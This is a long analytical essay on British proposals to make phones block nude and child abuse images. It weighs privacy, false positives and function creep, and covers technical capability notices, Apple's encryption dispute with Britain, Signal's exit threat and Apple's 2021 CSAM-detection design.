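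1. Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send nude images, so devices must block them everywhere, including in the camera and other companies' apps.
2. The filters should be on by default, without any action by parents.
3. The only way to take, view or send such images should be for an adult to pass a robust age check.

In November a group of MPs and peers called for adults' phones and tablets to block child abuse images too, including those made with AI. The group, led by Nash and Jess Phillips, a Labour MP who was safeguarding minister until May, also wants a compulsory update for devices already sold. *Jess Phillips calls for devices to block child sexual abuse images* (News Made Clear, 2026) relays a BBC report that Phillips made the call at the launch of a policy report in Parliament. If the government doesn't adopt the proposal, Nash intends to attach it to a planned national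 security bill. *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones* (Lynch, 2026) reports that Nandy said on 1 December that the government was considering a requirement for all smartphones. About 50 Labour MPs reportedly support such blocking.

| Proposal | Whose devices | What they must block | Ban on sending data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the schools bill | Everyone's | Child abuse images | None in the text | Failed |
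| Amendment to the crime bill | Everyone's | Child abuse images | Yes | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
| Government plan | Anyone's who hasn't proved they are an adult | All nude images | Promised in June, absent from the September principles | Law in preparation |
| November call | Everyone's | Child abuse images, including AI-generated ones | Supporters say reports wouldn't be needed | Under consideration in December 2026 |

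### The case for blocking

Supporters want to prevent abuse images from being made, since removing them afterwards rarely undoes the harm. In a typical case of sexual extortion, someone persuades a child to send a nude photo and then threatens to publish it. If the child's camera blocks the photo, the blackmailer has nothing to publish. The Internet Watch Foundation's *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* predicts an immediate benefit for this reason. The foundation, a charity that finds child abuse images and gets them taken down, runs a service where children can report pictures of themselves. The service received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025.

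Livestreamed abuse is even harder to deal with after the event, because the stream may be gone before anyone can report it. Nash also argued that arrests alone can't solve the problem. He told the Lords that the National Crime Agency reports 1,000 arrests a month and that estimates put the number of offenders in Britain at well over half a million. At that rate, arresting half a million people would take more than 40 years, even if nobody else offended.

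Supporters also say that blocking needn't invade anyone's privacy. International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking organisation, describes software that runs entirely on the device and stops an illegal image from reaching the screen, the storage or the network. In its June announcement, the government told companies to introduce blocking without collecting any data. In a survey in the Internet Watch Foundation's *High public concern at spread of child sexual abuse images and videos* (2025), 88 percent of British adults said the government should require companies to check for abuse images before people upload them to encrypted services.

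The figures in the debate support different versions of the law. The government says 91 percent of the child abuse reports recorded in 2024 contained images children had made of themselves, which is a reason to act on children's phones. A reason to act on adults' phones is the foundation's finding that 73 percent of the material it analysed in 2025 was not self-generated, which International Justice Mission cites in a statement carried by Medianet (2026).

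Both figures may be right. They cover different years, and a report counts towards the 91 percent if it contains even one self-made image. The share of images that blocking on children's phones could prevent may therefore be well below 91 percent. Nandy told MPs that 91 percent "of these images" were self-generated, and Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the official record of the debate, marks a correction at that passage.

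### Errors, age checks and security

A phone known to belong to a child needs only to detect nudity. An adult's phone would also have to estimate the age of the person in the picture, because adults may lawfully look at nude adults. Nash conceded that it can be difficult to tell 16- and 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, and suggested that the government might start with younger children.

Nash, who declared to the Lords that he invests in many software companies, put the required false-positive rate at under 1 percent. That is much too high for software that checks everything on the screen. At 1 percent, someone who sees 300 harmless pictures a day in chats, feeds and websites would lose three of them daily. At 0.01 percent, they would lose about one a month. The errors would also affect some people more than others, because a classifier is more likely to wrongly flag a parent's photo of a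 child at the beach than a picture of a car. Bergmann notes that the November proposals do not specify how reliable the detection must be or what happens after a mistake.

The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, lists pictures that a nudity filter might wrongly block, including medical photos meant for a doctor, breastfeeding advice and the "Napalm girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. *Nudity scanning tech will leave us more exposed* (Cowburn, 2026) adds that somebody could alter a lawful image so that it sets off the filter. An attacker might use this method to suppress a political image without anyone changing the list of forbidden categories.

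Cowburn also objects that adults would have to give an age-checking company their official identification or biometric data, or accept a restricted phone. Safety software can itself create dangers. HMD, a phone maker, took its Fuse phone for children off sale after security flaws emerged in the safeguarding system. Ministers had promoted the product as protection, but a researcher said the flaws could expose a child's live location.

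Cowburn would prefer to let parents choose blocking for their children. This would keep the software off most adults' phones, making it less useful to a later government. But the children most at risk may have parents who would never turn it on. The government says existing protections are often off by default, and regards that as part of the problem.

### How blocking differs from reporting

A phone that only blocks needs an image, a score and a decision, and it can discard all three a moment later. The phone's owner loses access to a picture, but nobody else learns that it existed. To make the phone report its owner, a vendor would have to add:

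- a record of what the phone detected, probably with a copy of the image
- an identifier, such as the owner's account or SIM card number
- code to send the record to a server
- someone to receive it and act on it, usually under a new legal power.

The technical additions would be modest and would mostly connect existing parts. A phone already stores its owner's account details and SIM card number, and it already sends crash reports to its maker.

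Errors would be a bigger obstacle. If 50 million phones each wrongly flagged three pictures a day, they would produce 150 million false reports daily. Police already struggle with far fewer. According to a figure from Germany's federal police that Bergmann cites, almost half of some 206,000 tips from the United States in 2024 turned out not to involve a crime. To produce usable reports, a vendor would have to report only the highest-scoring images, send matches for a second check or build a much better classifier.

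Nash's privacy rule addressed this danger by requiring that the software "does not, and cannot be used to" transmit data from the device. The "cannot" requirement is difficult to meet. A vendor could run the classifier in a sealed compartment without network access, but the compartment would still have to signal to the operating system which images to block. The operating system has network access, so another component could record those decisions and transmit them. A later update could also remove the compartment. The rule would have made reporting illegal and given the owner grounds for complaint, but software alone could not have made reporting impossible.

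Signal predicts in *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2026) that governments will use such tools to report people automatically. The pressure to do this could come from people with no repressive aims. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, responding to the November call in *BBC* (2026), objects that blocking does "nothing to bring child abusers to justice". The group wants better-funded, targeted policing instead, but the same complaint could lead a minister to favour automatic reporting. If a phone detects live abuse and only blanks the screen, the child is still in the room with the abuser. Once one such case became public, a law that barred phones from alerting anyone would be hard to defend.

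Blocking can be repressive even if the device reports nothing. The British plan extends to the camera, and a government that applied the same method to images of police beating demonstrators could prevent witnesses from recording the evidence. A ban on sending data from the device would not prevent this.

### The function-creep argument

The critics' main prediction is that detection will spread to other kinds of content. Signal's statement warns of a system that detects "nudity today and political speech tomorrow" and calls the expansion inevitable. Cowburn makes a milder claim, that adding categories would be fairly easy once the software was in place. Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

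1. The law puts a classifier on the country's phones.
2. Adding another category is cheap.
3. A later government wants another category.
4. Nothing stops that government.

#### The classifier exists

Apple's and Google's phones can already detect nudity, so a British law would not create that part of the risk. The law's main technical addition would be a check that covers the whole device. At present, Google's component runs only when an app requests it, and Apple's warnings appear only in certain apps and features. To block nude images everywhere, the operating system would have to examine each picture before saving it from the camera and again before showing it on the screen.

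This checkpoint would work with any classifier, even inside encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. A government that wanted to suppress protest photos would have little use for the nudity model, but it could use the checkpoint almost unchanged. This makes the argument's first step stronger than its usual wording suggests.

#### Adding a category is cheap

Apple has already extended its nudity warnings to gore and violence. The nudity model couldn't recognise protest banners, but a vendor could deliver a second model in an ordinary update. If the device already runs a general-purpose model, the vendor could edit the policy file instead.

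How hard it would be legally to extend detection to other content depends on how Parliament words the law. Both of Nash's amendments would have let ministers add new kinds of device by regulation, with the approval of both Houses, but not new kinds of content. They defined the forbidden images through existing laws on indecent pictures of children, so ministers would have needed new legislation to add protest banners. The government's three principles do not specify who could change the category of images. If its bill let ministers do so by regulation, the change would be almost as easy legally as it is technically.

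#### A later government wants another category

Britain has a precedent in web blocking. BT, a large internet provider, had built a system called Cleanfeed to block pages containing child abuse images. In *Twentieth Century Fox v BT* (2011), the High Court ordered BT to use it against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The order was cheap to carry out because the system already existed. Expanding the system's use from child abuse to copyright was function creep, but a court ordered it openly after hearing BT's objections, and the new target wasn't political.

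Signal's statement links to a 2023 article by the news site Balkan Insight, which reported that Europol, the EU's police agency, had sought unlimited access to data under the EU's proposed child abuse law. Such a request shows that an agency may want more data than the original purpose requires, but not that it will get the data or that it wants to pursue dissidents.

The risk that a government would try to add political content accumulates over time, although this evidence is too weak to call an attempt "inevitable". If the chance of an attempt were 2 percent each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one over 30 years would be about 45 percent. At 0.5 percent a year, it would be about 14 percent. Nobody knows the true rate, but a phone feature that began as child protection could easily outlast several governments. Britain changed prime ministers between the June demand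 and the September decision to legislate.

#### Nothing stops it

This is the weakest step for Britain. Under wording like Nash's, a government would have to change the law in public, win votes in Parliament and face the courts and the press. Apple or Google might also refuse to comply. These checks could fail, but together they provide meaningful protection.

Democratic safeguards protect less well against a government that doesn't need a new law. If Abelson and colleagues are right that existing British laws could force companies to retarget a scanner, the risk comes from combining the scanner with powers that Parliament granted earlier for other purposes. A child-protection law could reduce that risk by barring the use of those powers to change what the software detects. A later Parliament could repeal that clause, but it would have to do so in public.

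The June promise that companies would collect no data isn't binding. It appeared in a news announcement by the previous prime minister's government, and the September principles don't repeat it. Nash's amendment to the crime bill would have put a similar promise into binding regulations.

For Britain, the argument gives good reason to think detection could expand to other crimes, but much weaker reason to think it would expand to political speech. The difference matters less in a country where the government controls parliament and the courts, because the argument's fourth step could be close to literally true there.

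### Whether the call to cover adults is function creep

The November proposal can look like function creep. In June, ministers said they wanted to protect children's devices and that the change wouldn't affect adults who had verified their age. Five months later, a former minister called for compulsory detection on adults' phones, and within weeks the government was considering it.

The dates are evidence against treating these calls for a wider law as function creep. Nash had asked for detection on everyone's devices before the government announced its narrower plan. International Justice Mission called for blocking on adults' devices in June, in the same statement that welcomed the British announcement. Both have tried to persuade Parliament in public, with reasons and figures that their opponents can answer, whereas function creep often happens without officials having to ask again.

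Child-protection groups do not all ask for the same thing. In *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026), the NSPCC, a children's charity working with parliamentarians, calls for blocking on children's smartphones.

The campaign still provides some evidence for the critics. Once a government has accepted that phones should check images for child users, it is easier to argue for checking adults' images too, because companies will have already built most of the system. International Justice Mission used the British announcement this way, citing it as a sign of "global momentum". The extension would also remove an important safeguard, since adults can turn the detection off after an age check under the government's plan, but nobody could under the November proposal.

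If Parliament adopts the wider rule after a full debate, it will have made a democratic decision about child protection. Function creep would occur if officials later used the on-device detection for a purpose Parliament never discussed. The wider rule would make that misuse more serious because dissidents would have no unfiltered phones to use.

### The EU's proposed regulation

The European Union has debated a related law since 2022, when the European Commission proposed letting authorities order online services to search for child abuse material. To comply, an encrypted messaging service would have had to scan on users' devices or weaken its encryption. In November 2025, the member states' governments agreed on a version that would drop compulsory scanning orders but let companies continue to scan voluntarily.

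The EU's proposed CSAR had not passed when negotiations resumed in September 2026, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF Launches Provocative Petition Urging EU to Pass CSAR*. It therefore does not yet require anyone to scan. The governments' version would not require scanning even if it passed, but the final text could still differ.

The foundation wants a strong law because companies can stop voluntary scanning. Its campaign page, *The petition no one would sign*, says that reports of abuse from EU services fell by 58 percent in 18 weeks after one large social media platform stopped scanning in 2020. The fall shows how much detection can depend on one company's choice, though it doesn't measure how much abuse occurred.

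The EU proposal mainly covers online services, whereas the British plan covers the device itself. A person can leave a messaging service that scans and use another, but changing apps does not avoid checks made by the operating system.

### Effects in other countries

A British law could give a foreign government an example to cite. SafeToNet, a company that sells blocking software for phones, said it hoped Britain would inspire other countries. International Justice Mission was already citing the British announcement in its campaign in Australia that month. Both want to protect children, but a repressive government could claim the same aim, as China did with Green Dam.

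A working detection system would be more useful to a repressive government than the example set by a democracy's law. To comply with British law, Apple and Google would have to build the on-device check, make it fast enough for everyday use and connect it to a regional configuration. Another country could then supply its own category of content to detect and ask the companies to turn the system on there. This would take them much less work than building a filter for one small market.

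The governments with the worst records may gain the least from a British detection law. China reportedly obtained a content filter for Apple's AI without any British precedent, and Russia put its own messenger on every new phone. A British system would make more difference to a government that lacks China's market power and can't replace WhatsApp with its own app. Apple and Google could currently tell such a government that the system it wants doesn't exist, but after a British law they would have to refuse to switch on something they had already built.

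## Whether a company can refuse a government's order

Whether Apple or Google could refuse to turn on a detection system for another government depends on what that government could do to them. The fourth premise is that governments can make vendors comply, and they might try in three main ways. They can issue a legal order, which the company may challenge in court but must obey if it loses. They can threaten its sales, for example by withholding a licence. They can also target people and property in the country, by prosecuting a local manager or closing a factory. Criminal liability for executives, which British ministers considered, would be an example of this third method.

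A company can appeal an order or leave the market, but leaving doesn't help an employee whom the police have already arrested. A vendor that makes its phones in the country also risks losing that production as well as its local sales.

### Britain's technical capability notices

The technical capability notice is the closest thing in British law to a secret compelled update. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister can give one to a telecommunications operator so that the company can help if the police or intelligence agencies later obtain a warrant. The notice may require the company to remove encryption that it has applied, including outside Britain. *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) points out that the notice does not itself authorise surveillance.

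Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the company and consider the number of users, the cost and whether compliance is technically feasible. A Judicial Commissioner, one of the judges who oversee surveillance powers, must approve the decision. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* then forbids the company and its employees, without the minister's permission, to reveal that the notice exists. The notice expires after two years unless the minister renews it or adds new requirements.

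None of these provisions mentions AI models or policy files. The closest wording is in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*, which allow a notice to require a company to maintain a capability for "interference with equipment" to obtain communications or other information. The notice can also require the company to modify or develop the systems needed for this. The regulations exempt operators that serve 10,000 people or fewer from this duty, but that exemption would not cover a large phone maker.

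Suppose a minister wanted iPhones to look for a protest poster. If a suspect's phone reported which photos showed the poster, it would be obtaining information, so the wording might cover the change if there was also a warrant. If phones only blocked the poster, nobody would obtain anything, and the minister would have no obvious basis for the order. Both readings are untested. Privacy International (2023), a campaign group, argued that a notice might force a company to leave a flaw unrepaired or send its users false security updates. A vendor could deliver an altered policy file the same way.

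Britain would find it hard to enforce such a notice against a foreign company. A minister can ask a court for an injunction against a company outside the United Kingdom only if the notice concerns intercepting communications or obtaining records about them, such as who contacted whom. That excludes notices about interfering with equipment, the kind most like a compelled update. The foreign company would still have a legal duty to comply, and a court could act against a British subsidiary that had received its own notice.

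Under the Act's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, a minister can also secretly require a company that has helped with warrants to report certain changes to its services before making them. Regulations determine which changes a minister can require companies to report. If these included stronger encryption, for example, the government would have time to prepare a technical capability notice before the new protection reached anyone's phone.

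### Apple's encryption dispute with Britain

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice about data stored in iCloud, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data only on the owner's devices, so Apple can't decrypt that data even with a warrant. The notice covered customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

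*Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K*, a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on Cryptography Engineering, sets out Apple's options if Britain demanded a secret change for all users. Apple could fight the order in court, shut down the encrypted service in Britain or leave the country. Green thought Apple could not agree to the demand, because China, the European Union or the United States might then demand the same access.

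Apple fought the order and also stopped offering the setting to new British users from 21 February 2025. Apple lists ten kinds of data that they can no longer protect with it, including backups, photos, notes and voice memos. The change did not affect iMessage, FaceTime or the 15 kinds of data that Apple encrypts end to end by default, such as health records. Apple said it could not automatically turn the setting off for existing users, who would have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts. Apple had still not set a deadline for this in November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

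Withdrawing a protection from one country is itself a regional configuration. A new iPhone owner in Dublin can back up photos in a form that Apple can't read, but a new owner in Manchester with the same phone and software version can't. The Manchester phone only lacks a setting and doesn't scan or report anything, but police with a warrant can now get photos from Apple that they would otherwise have had to get from the phone.

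American pressure then changed the order's geographical scope. The judgment on the case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from July 2025 in which a British official described the American vice-president as "very annoyed" and expected the Home Office to back down. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data. But the Home Office reportedly issued another order in September, and the newspaper's British sources said that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it.

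The new notice targeted "British users", according to a newspaper report cited in Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a demand that Britain narrowed after losing the earlier fight. Apple's large home market had given it a powerful ally, but that ally mainly wanted to protect Americans. Britain removed much of the ally's reason to object by limiting the order to its own residents. A government that wanted to change the AI on its own citizens' phones could limit its order in the same way.

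Whether Apple refused or complied is open to interpretation. The company says it has never built a back door and never will. A government spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) concludes that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature, though the notice's terms remain secret. On this reading, Apple refused to weaken the encrypted service but gave the government access to much of the data the service would have protected. This did not require Apple to secretly alter anyone's software, so the case is weaker evidence that Apple would install a hidden scanner.

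The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* notes that when Advanced Data Protection is on, any search for illegal images has to happen on the device, before encryption. A vendor that refuses to hold the encryption keys therefore makes its servers less useful to the police but gives a government more reason to want a scanner on the phone.

The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after a "change of circumstances". Apple brought another in July 2026, questioning whether the government can use the Act to regulate the security features a company offers. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. If the current notice dates from September 2025, it will expire in September 2027 unless ministers renew or add to it.

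### How secrecy affects the decision

For almost two years, the British government refused to confirm that Apple had received a notice. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, decided that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held any information about one, as ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records. In November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri call this the first time a court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a notice against the government's wishes.

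The tribunal inferred that the government had already authorised officials to brief the press. According to Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, it held that anyone with even a passing interest in the subject already knew about the notice. Leaks and a visible change to Apple's service revealed the notice's existence, but its contents are still secret.

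Secrecy also gave Britain some control over whom Apple could ask for help. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice-president, the US attorney general and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in further detail with Congress.

Secrecy can weaken a company's commercial reasons to refuse an order. Suppose a vendor earns 4 percent of its worldwide profit in a country and would lose all of it by leaving. If it obeys the order and customers elsewhere find out, some of them will stop buying its phones. On these figures alone, leaving is more profitable only if the vendor expects obeying to reduce its profit in other countries by more than about 4.2 percent (4 ÷ 96). If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone finds out, the loss after discovery would have to exceed about 42 percent. The figures are invented, and they leave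 out the company's principles and the legal risks of obeying.

The chance of discovery may not be that low. Cryptography Engineering argues that a separate British version of Apple's system would work differently from the American one, and researchers would start asking why. This argument is convincing for an encryption system, where the difference affects how Apple stores the keys, but less so for a policy file, where regional differences can be routine and easy to overlook.

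The known cases probably make refusal look more common than it is. A company that fights an order may appear in court records and newspapers, while one that quietly obeys may leave no public trace.

### The FBI's demand in 2016

Nine years before the British notice, Apple resisted an order from its own government. The FBI wanted the company to write software that would bypass the protections on an alleged terrorist's iPhone. The software would have resembled a targeted update, since it was meant for one particular phone. Apple argued that complying would weaken encryption on all its phones, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, defended that position in a public letter.

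Apple could hardly threaten to leave the United States, its large home market, but it could argue its case in a public letter. A company that receives a British notice can't publish such a letter without the minister's permission.

The FBI's demand was also much narrower than an order to scan a whole country. It concerned one phone and a serious crime, so many people would sympathise with the police. Apple's refusal is therefore good evidence that a vendor may resist even when resistance is unpopular. It is weaker evidence of what Apple would do if a foreign government threatened its factories or employees, because the FBI dispute was about a legal demand.

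### Signal's threat to leave Britain

In June 2026, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, again threatened to withdraw the app from Britain over the country's plan to block nude images on phones. She said Signal "would rather exit a market than undermine the technical guarantees" that people rely on, according to The Star's *Signal's Whittaker threatens UK exit amid phone-screening plan*.

Signal has less to lose from leaving a country than a phone maker does. It is a non-profit, and Whittaker (2023) says in *Standing firm against threats to private and safe communication* that this structure prevents market forces from pressuring it to put profit above users' safety. Privacy is also the main reason people use Signal. If it weakened its encryption to stay in Britain, it might lose the trust of users elsewhere.

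The threat is still untested. Whittaker made it in February 2023 over the Online Safety Bill, which became law later that year, and Signal was still available in Britain when she repeated it. She has been consistent, but that does not show what Signal would do if it received an enforceable order to scan messages.

Leaving a market also puts little pressure on a repressive government that wants the service gone, and the government could treat the departure as a success. Russia, for example, blocked Signal in 2024. British ministers would probably be more embarrassed to lose an app that journalists and officials might use.

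Signal can sometimes refuse a government's order and still serve its users. After Iran blocked the app, Signal worked with volunteers to set up proxies, servers that relay traffic around a block. A phone maker would find it much harder to keep serving users after a refusal, because it has to get handsets into the country, sell them and repair them.

Signal also cannot protect its users from checks built into the phone's operating system. The app could leave Britain in protest, but its former users' phones would still run the checks.

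### Vendors with less room to refuse

A domestic vendor may be unable to avoid an order by leaving the market. VK, which runs the Max messenger, can't credibly threaten to leave Russia because it depends on the Russian market and operates within reach of the Russian authorities. A foreign government is also unlikely to defend it. There is no public evidence that Russia has ordered VK to alter the AI model in Max, but VK would have little power to refuse such an order.

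Foreign companies in China have more choice, but refusing can mean selling their devices there without AI features. Generative AI there needs the government's approval, so officials can influence a model or a policy file by withholding approval, without ordering the company to do anything. Apple went without its AI features in China for about two years, either by choice or because it could not get approval, and then accepted the conditions.

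Green notes in Cryptography Engineering that Apple already runs a separate zone in China for many iCloud security products, because Chinese laws require it to keep server hardware and encryption keys in the country. According to press reports, Apple says it doesn't break its end-to-end encryption for the Chinese government. Green finds this somewhat credible because the people he would expect to resign if it were untrue still seem to be at the company. Laws about where a company keeps its keys don't directly apply to an AI model on a phone, but they can make it easier for the state to obtain data that the phone sends to a server.

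India's 2025 order required the installation of an app, Sanchar Saathi. Whether India could use similar powers to change an AI model or a policy file is untested. The order's withdrawal suggests that foreign vendors can successfully resist an order when it is public and people in the country also oppose it, but a secret order would remove both conditions.

Australia may be able to compel a company more directly. If Abelson and colleagues are right that its laws could force a company to retarget a scanner, an Australian order could require changes to a policy file or to the list of images a phone searches for. This is their interpretation, not a court ruling, and it concerns retargeting an existing scanner, which is a smaller demand than building a new one.

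### Whether building a capability makes refusal harder

A vendor that has never built a scanner can tell a government that it is unable to comply. This usually isn't literally true, since a large company could write most of the software a government wants, but the company can point to the time, the cost and the risk of new security flaws. Once the scanner is on every phone, most of those objections no longer apply, and a vendor that refuses has to say that it is unwilling to comply.

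British law gives this argument some force. Before issuing a notice, a minister must consider its technical feasibility and likely cost, and a vendor that has already built the system has weaker objections on both grounds. The government's statement about Apple also relies on an existing capability. It describes the notice as requiring Apple to keep helping the police as it has for years, which sounds more modest than requiring it to create a new kind of access. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that once reported abuse images and wanted to stop.

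Running a service differently in one country can make it harder for a company to refuse another government's order. Apple can tell Britain that a separate national version of iCloud would be dangerous, but it can't say that such a version is impossible to operate, because it already runs separate arrangements in China. Keeping servers and keys in one country is different from breaking end-to-end encryption there, but each exception still gives other governments a precedent to cite.

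Vendors have resisted government demands even when they had the technical means to comply. Apple could already sign software for individual iPhones when it refused the FBI, and it already held the keys to ordinary iCloud backups when it challenged Britain's notice. Vendors that objected to Sanchar Saathi could have delivered it through their usual update channels. In 2021 Apple also promised to refuse demands to extend its planned photo scanner beyond child abuse images. Whether a company refuses can depend as much on its reputation, its lawyers and public opposition as on its technical capabilities.

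But in each of these cases the government demanded a substantial change. Apple would have had to write new software for the FBI and give up an encrypted service in Britain, and phone makers in India would have had to install a new app. If phones already checked every image and a government only wanted another category added to a policy file, the vendor could still refuse on principle, but it would have fewer practical objections to raise in court.

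General-purpose AI further weakens the "cannot comply" defence. A vendor can no longer argue that its nudity classifier can't detect other content if the phone already has a model that can interpret most pictures and conversations. It can only argue that it hasn't built the other parts needed for surveillance, such as a check that covers every app or code that reports the results. A government can still order the vendor to build those parts, but the order would require more work, take longer to carry out and be easier to challenge.

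## Giving every country the same system

A vendor could regain some practical grounds for refusing government demands by giving every country the same model, list of forbidden content and threshold. A government that wanted to add a protest poster to the list would then have to demand a change to phones worldwide, giving people and governments elsewhere reason to object. Britain reduced American pressure over its iCloud demand by limiting it to British users. That would have been much harder with a system that had no regional settings.

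Giving every country the same system has a drawback, because countries can have good reasons to differ. If Apple gave every customer the filter that British ministers want, an adult in Canada would have to pass an age check before taking a nude photo. A uniform release therefore suits filters for content that nearly every country bans. The main example is Apple's plan to detect known child abuse images, which it announced in August 2021 and never launched.

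### Apple's 2021 design

In a review of the plan's security, Apple (2021) set itself the goal that users should not have to trust Apple, or any group of organisations under one government. The system would have worked in five steps:

1. Child-safety organisations would make fingerprints of known abuse images and send them to Apple.
2. Apple would keep only the fingerprints that at least two organisations under different governments had supplied, encrypt them and put the list in the operating system.
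3. Whenever a phone uploaded a photo to iCloud, it would compare the photo with the list and attach a "safety voucher" containing the encrypted result and a low-resolution copy.
4. Apple's servers could read the vouchers for matching photos only after the account had passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches.
5. The servers would check those photos with a second kind of fingerprint, and Apple's staff would then look at the low-resolution copies. If they saw child abuse, they would disable the account and report it.

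The list, the threshold and the matching code would all have been part of the signed operating system, and Apple promised never to update them separately. This would have ruled out the easiest way to tailor the system by region, which is to change a small settings file on phones in one country. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), every iPhone and iPad would have had the same list, so nobody could have targeted individuals with a special one.

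But phones with identical files can still behave differently. MacRumors' *Apple Addresses CSAM Detection Concerns, Will Consider Expanding System on Per-Country Basis* (2021) reported that Apple planned to offer the feature only in the United States at first and to consider other countries one at a time after a legal evaluation. A phone in Paris would have carried the same list as one in Chicago but not used it. 9to5Mac quoted a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that "a tweak of the configuration flags" could extend scanning from children's accounts to everyone's. A similar change could extend it from one country to another.

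A signature doesn't stop a vendor from signing two versions either. Apple said it could not give chosen users a different list because it distributes the same operating system worldwide, but it could change that practice. For its newer AI features, Apple's devices already download safety files separately from the operating system, and phones sold in mainland China reportedly receive their own filter. A developer's post, *Privacy And security Questions*, describes an Apple programming interface that returns the regulatory features that apply to the account on a device. To give every country the same AI today, Apple would have to standardise these components as well as the list.

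The two-organisation rule was a defence against a government pressuring its own child-safety body. Apple could not check the images itself, because only one non-governmental organisation in the United States may legally hold them. It therefore assumed that an organisation might submit other pictures by mistake or under coercion, and would have discarded any picture that came from only one country. Two cooperating governments could still have got a picture listed. Any two organisations would have been enough, so the rule would have become weaker as Apple added countries. Going from two organisations to ten would have raised the number of possible pairs from one to 45. Apple could have countered this by requiring more organisations to agree.

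The threshold relied on a technique called secret sharing. Suppose the secret is 5 and the threshold is two. Somebody draws the line y = 5 + 3x and hands out points on it, such as (1, 8) and (2, 11). Anyone with two points can redraw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 5, but someone with only one point can't rule out any secret. A threshold of 30 requires a curve that takes 30 points to redraw. Each matching photo would in effect have given Apple's server one more point, and with enough points the server could have decrypted the matching vouchers.

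When Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the American list, it found three false matches. It then assumed a much higher rate of one in a million and set the threshold at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. A threshold this high would also have made it hard for a government to find everyone who had saved one particular poster.

The threshold would have been easy to lower, however, and Apple had left such a wide margin for error that a much lower threshold would still have wrongly flagged few people. If 100 million people each stored 20,000 photos and errors were independent, then even at Apple's pessimistic error rate, a threshold of three would wrongly flag only about 130 of them, compared with nearly 2 million at a threshold of one.

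Human review would have protected people from a corrupted list. Apple's reviewers would have checked whether a picture showed child abuse, not whether it matched the list, so a reviewer who saw a protest poster would have sent the case to Apple's engineers and reported nobody. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that the second fingerprint check would have kept many false matches from reaching the reviewers. To catch people with the poster, a government would have had to control both the list and the reviewers. It might have done this in its own country by insisting that local staff review the pictures. The British plan would lack this safeguard because a system that blocks pictures without reporting anyone has no reviewers.

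Apple would also have published a root hash, a digest of the whole encrypted list, for each version of the operating system. Owners could have compared this hash with the one in their phone's settings, and an auditor visiting Apple could have confirmed that the list contained only entries shared by the organisations. These checks would have exposed a secret list for one country or person if the phone displayed the true hash, which outsiders could have confirmed only by inspecting the code.

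Apple could still have openly published a second root hash for another country, and owners could not have used the hash to learn what the listed pictures showed. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) points out that they couldn't have found out by testing photos either, because the phone could not have determined whether a photo matched.

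### Whether the safeguards would have lasted

Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing its design before launch, but warned that the two-organisation rule depended on Apple being able and willing to enforce it, and that Apple could stop doing so "locally or globally". Apple had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed a voting app linked to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. In their view, a company can write policies to reconcile conflicting national demands, but it will eventually comply wherever it has large sales or employs staff.

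They asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. If Apple accepted it, the rule would offer little protection. If Apple refused, it would have to decide for itself which governments were independent of each other, and other governments could press it to change its decision.

A single attacker might also get a picture listed without any government's cooperation. The attacker alters an abuse image until its fingerprint matches that of an innocent picture, such as a photo of the Tiananmen protests, and gets child-safety organisations to find it. The organisations list the altered image's fingerprint in good faith, and phones start matching the protest photo. Within 48 hours of NeuralHash's code being published, anonymous programmers had made images with matching fingerprints and released a tool for making more. Apple's second fingerprint check and its reviewers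 should have caught the resulting false matches, but only while Apple kept both.

Because publishing the listed images is illegal, an auditor can confirm that two organisations supplied the same fingerprint but has to trust them about the image it came from.

Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton University had reached a similar conclusion after building their own experimental system, a project that began two years earlier, according to 9to5Mac. Slashdot's *We Built a CSAM System Like Apple's* quotes their warning that a service "could simply swap in any content-matching database" without its users knowing.

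This is true of any phone, because Apple could send a malicious update to every iPhone in Russia whether or not it had built a scanner. But with the scanner already built, Apple would only need to supply a new list and lower the threshold. Apple's reported filter in China supports the critics' prediction that a company will stop giving every country the same system to keep a large market, although the filter controls what an AI produces and doesn't search anyone's photos.

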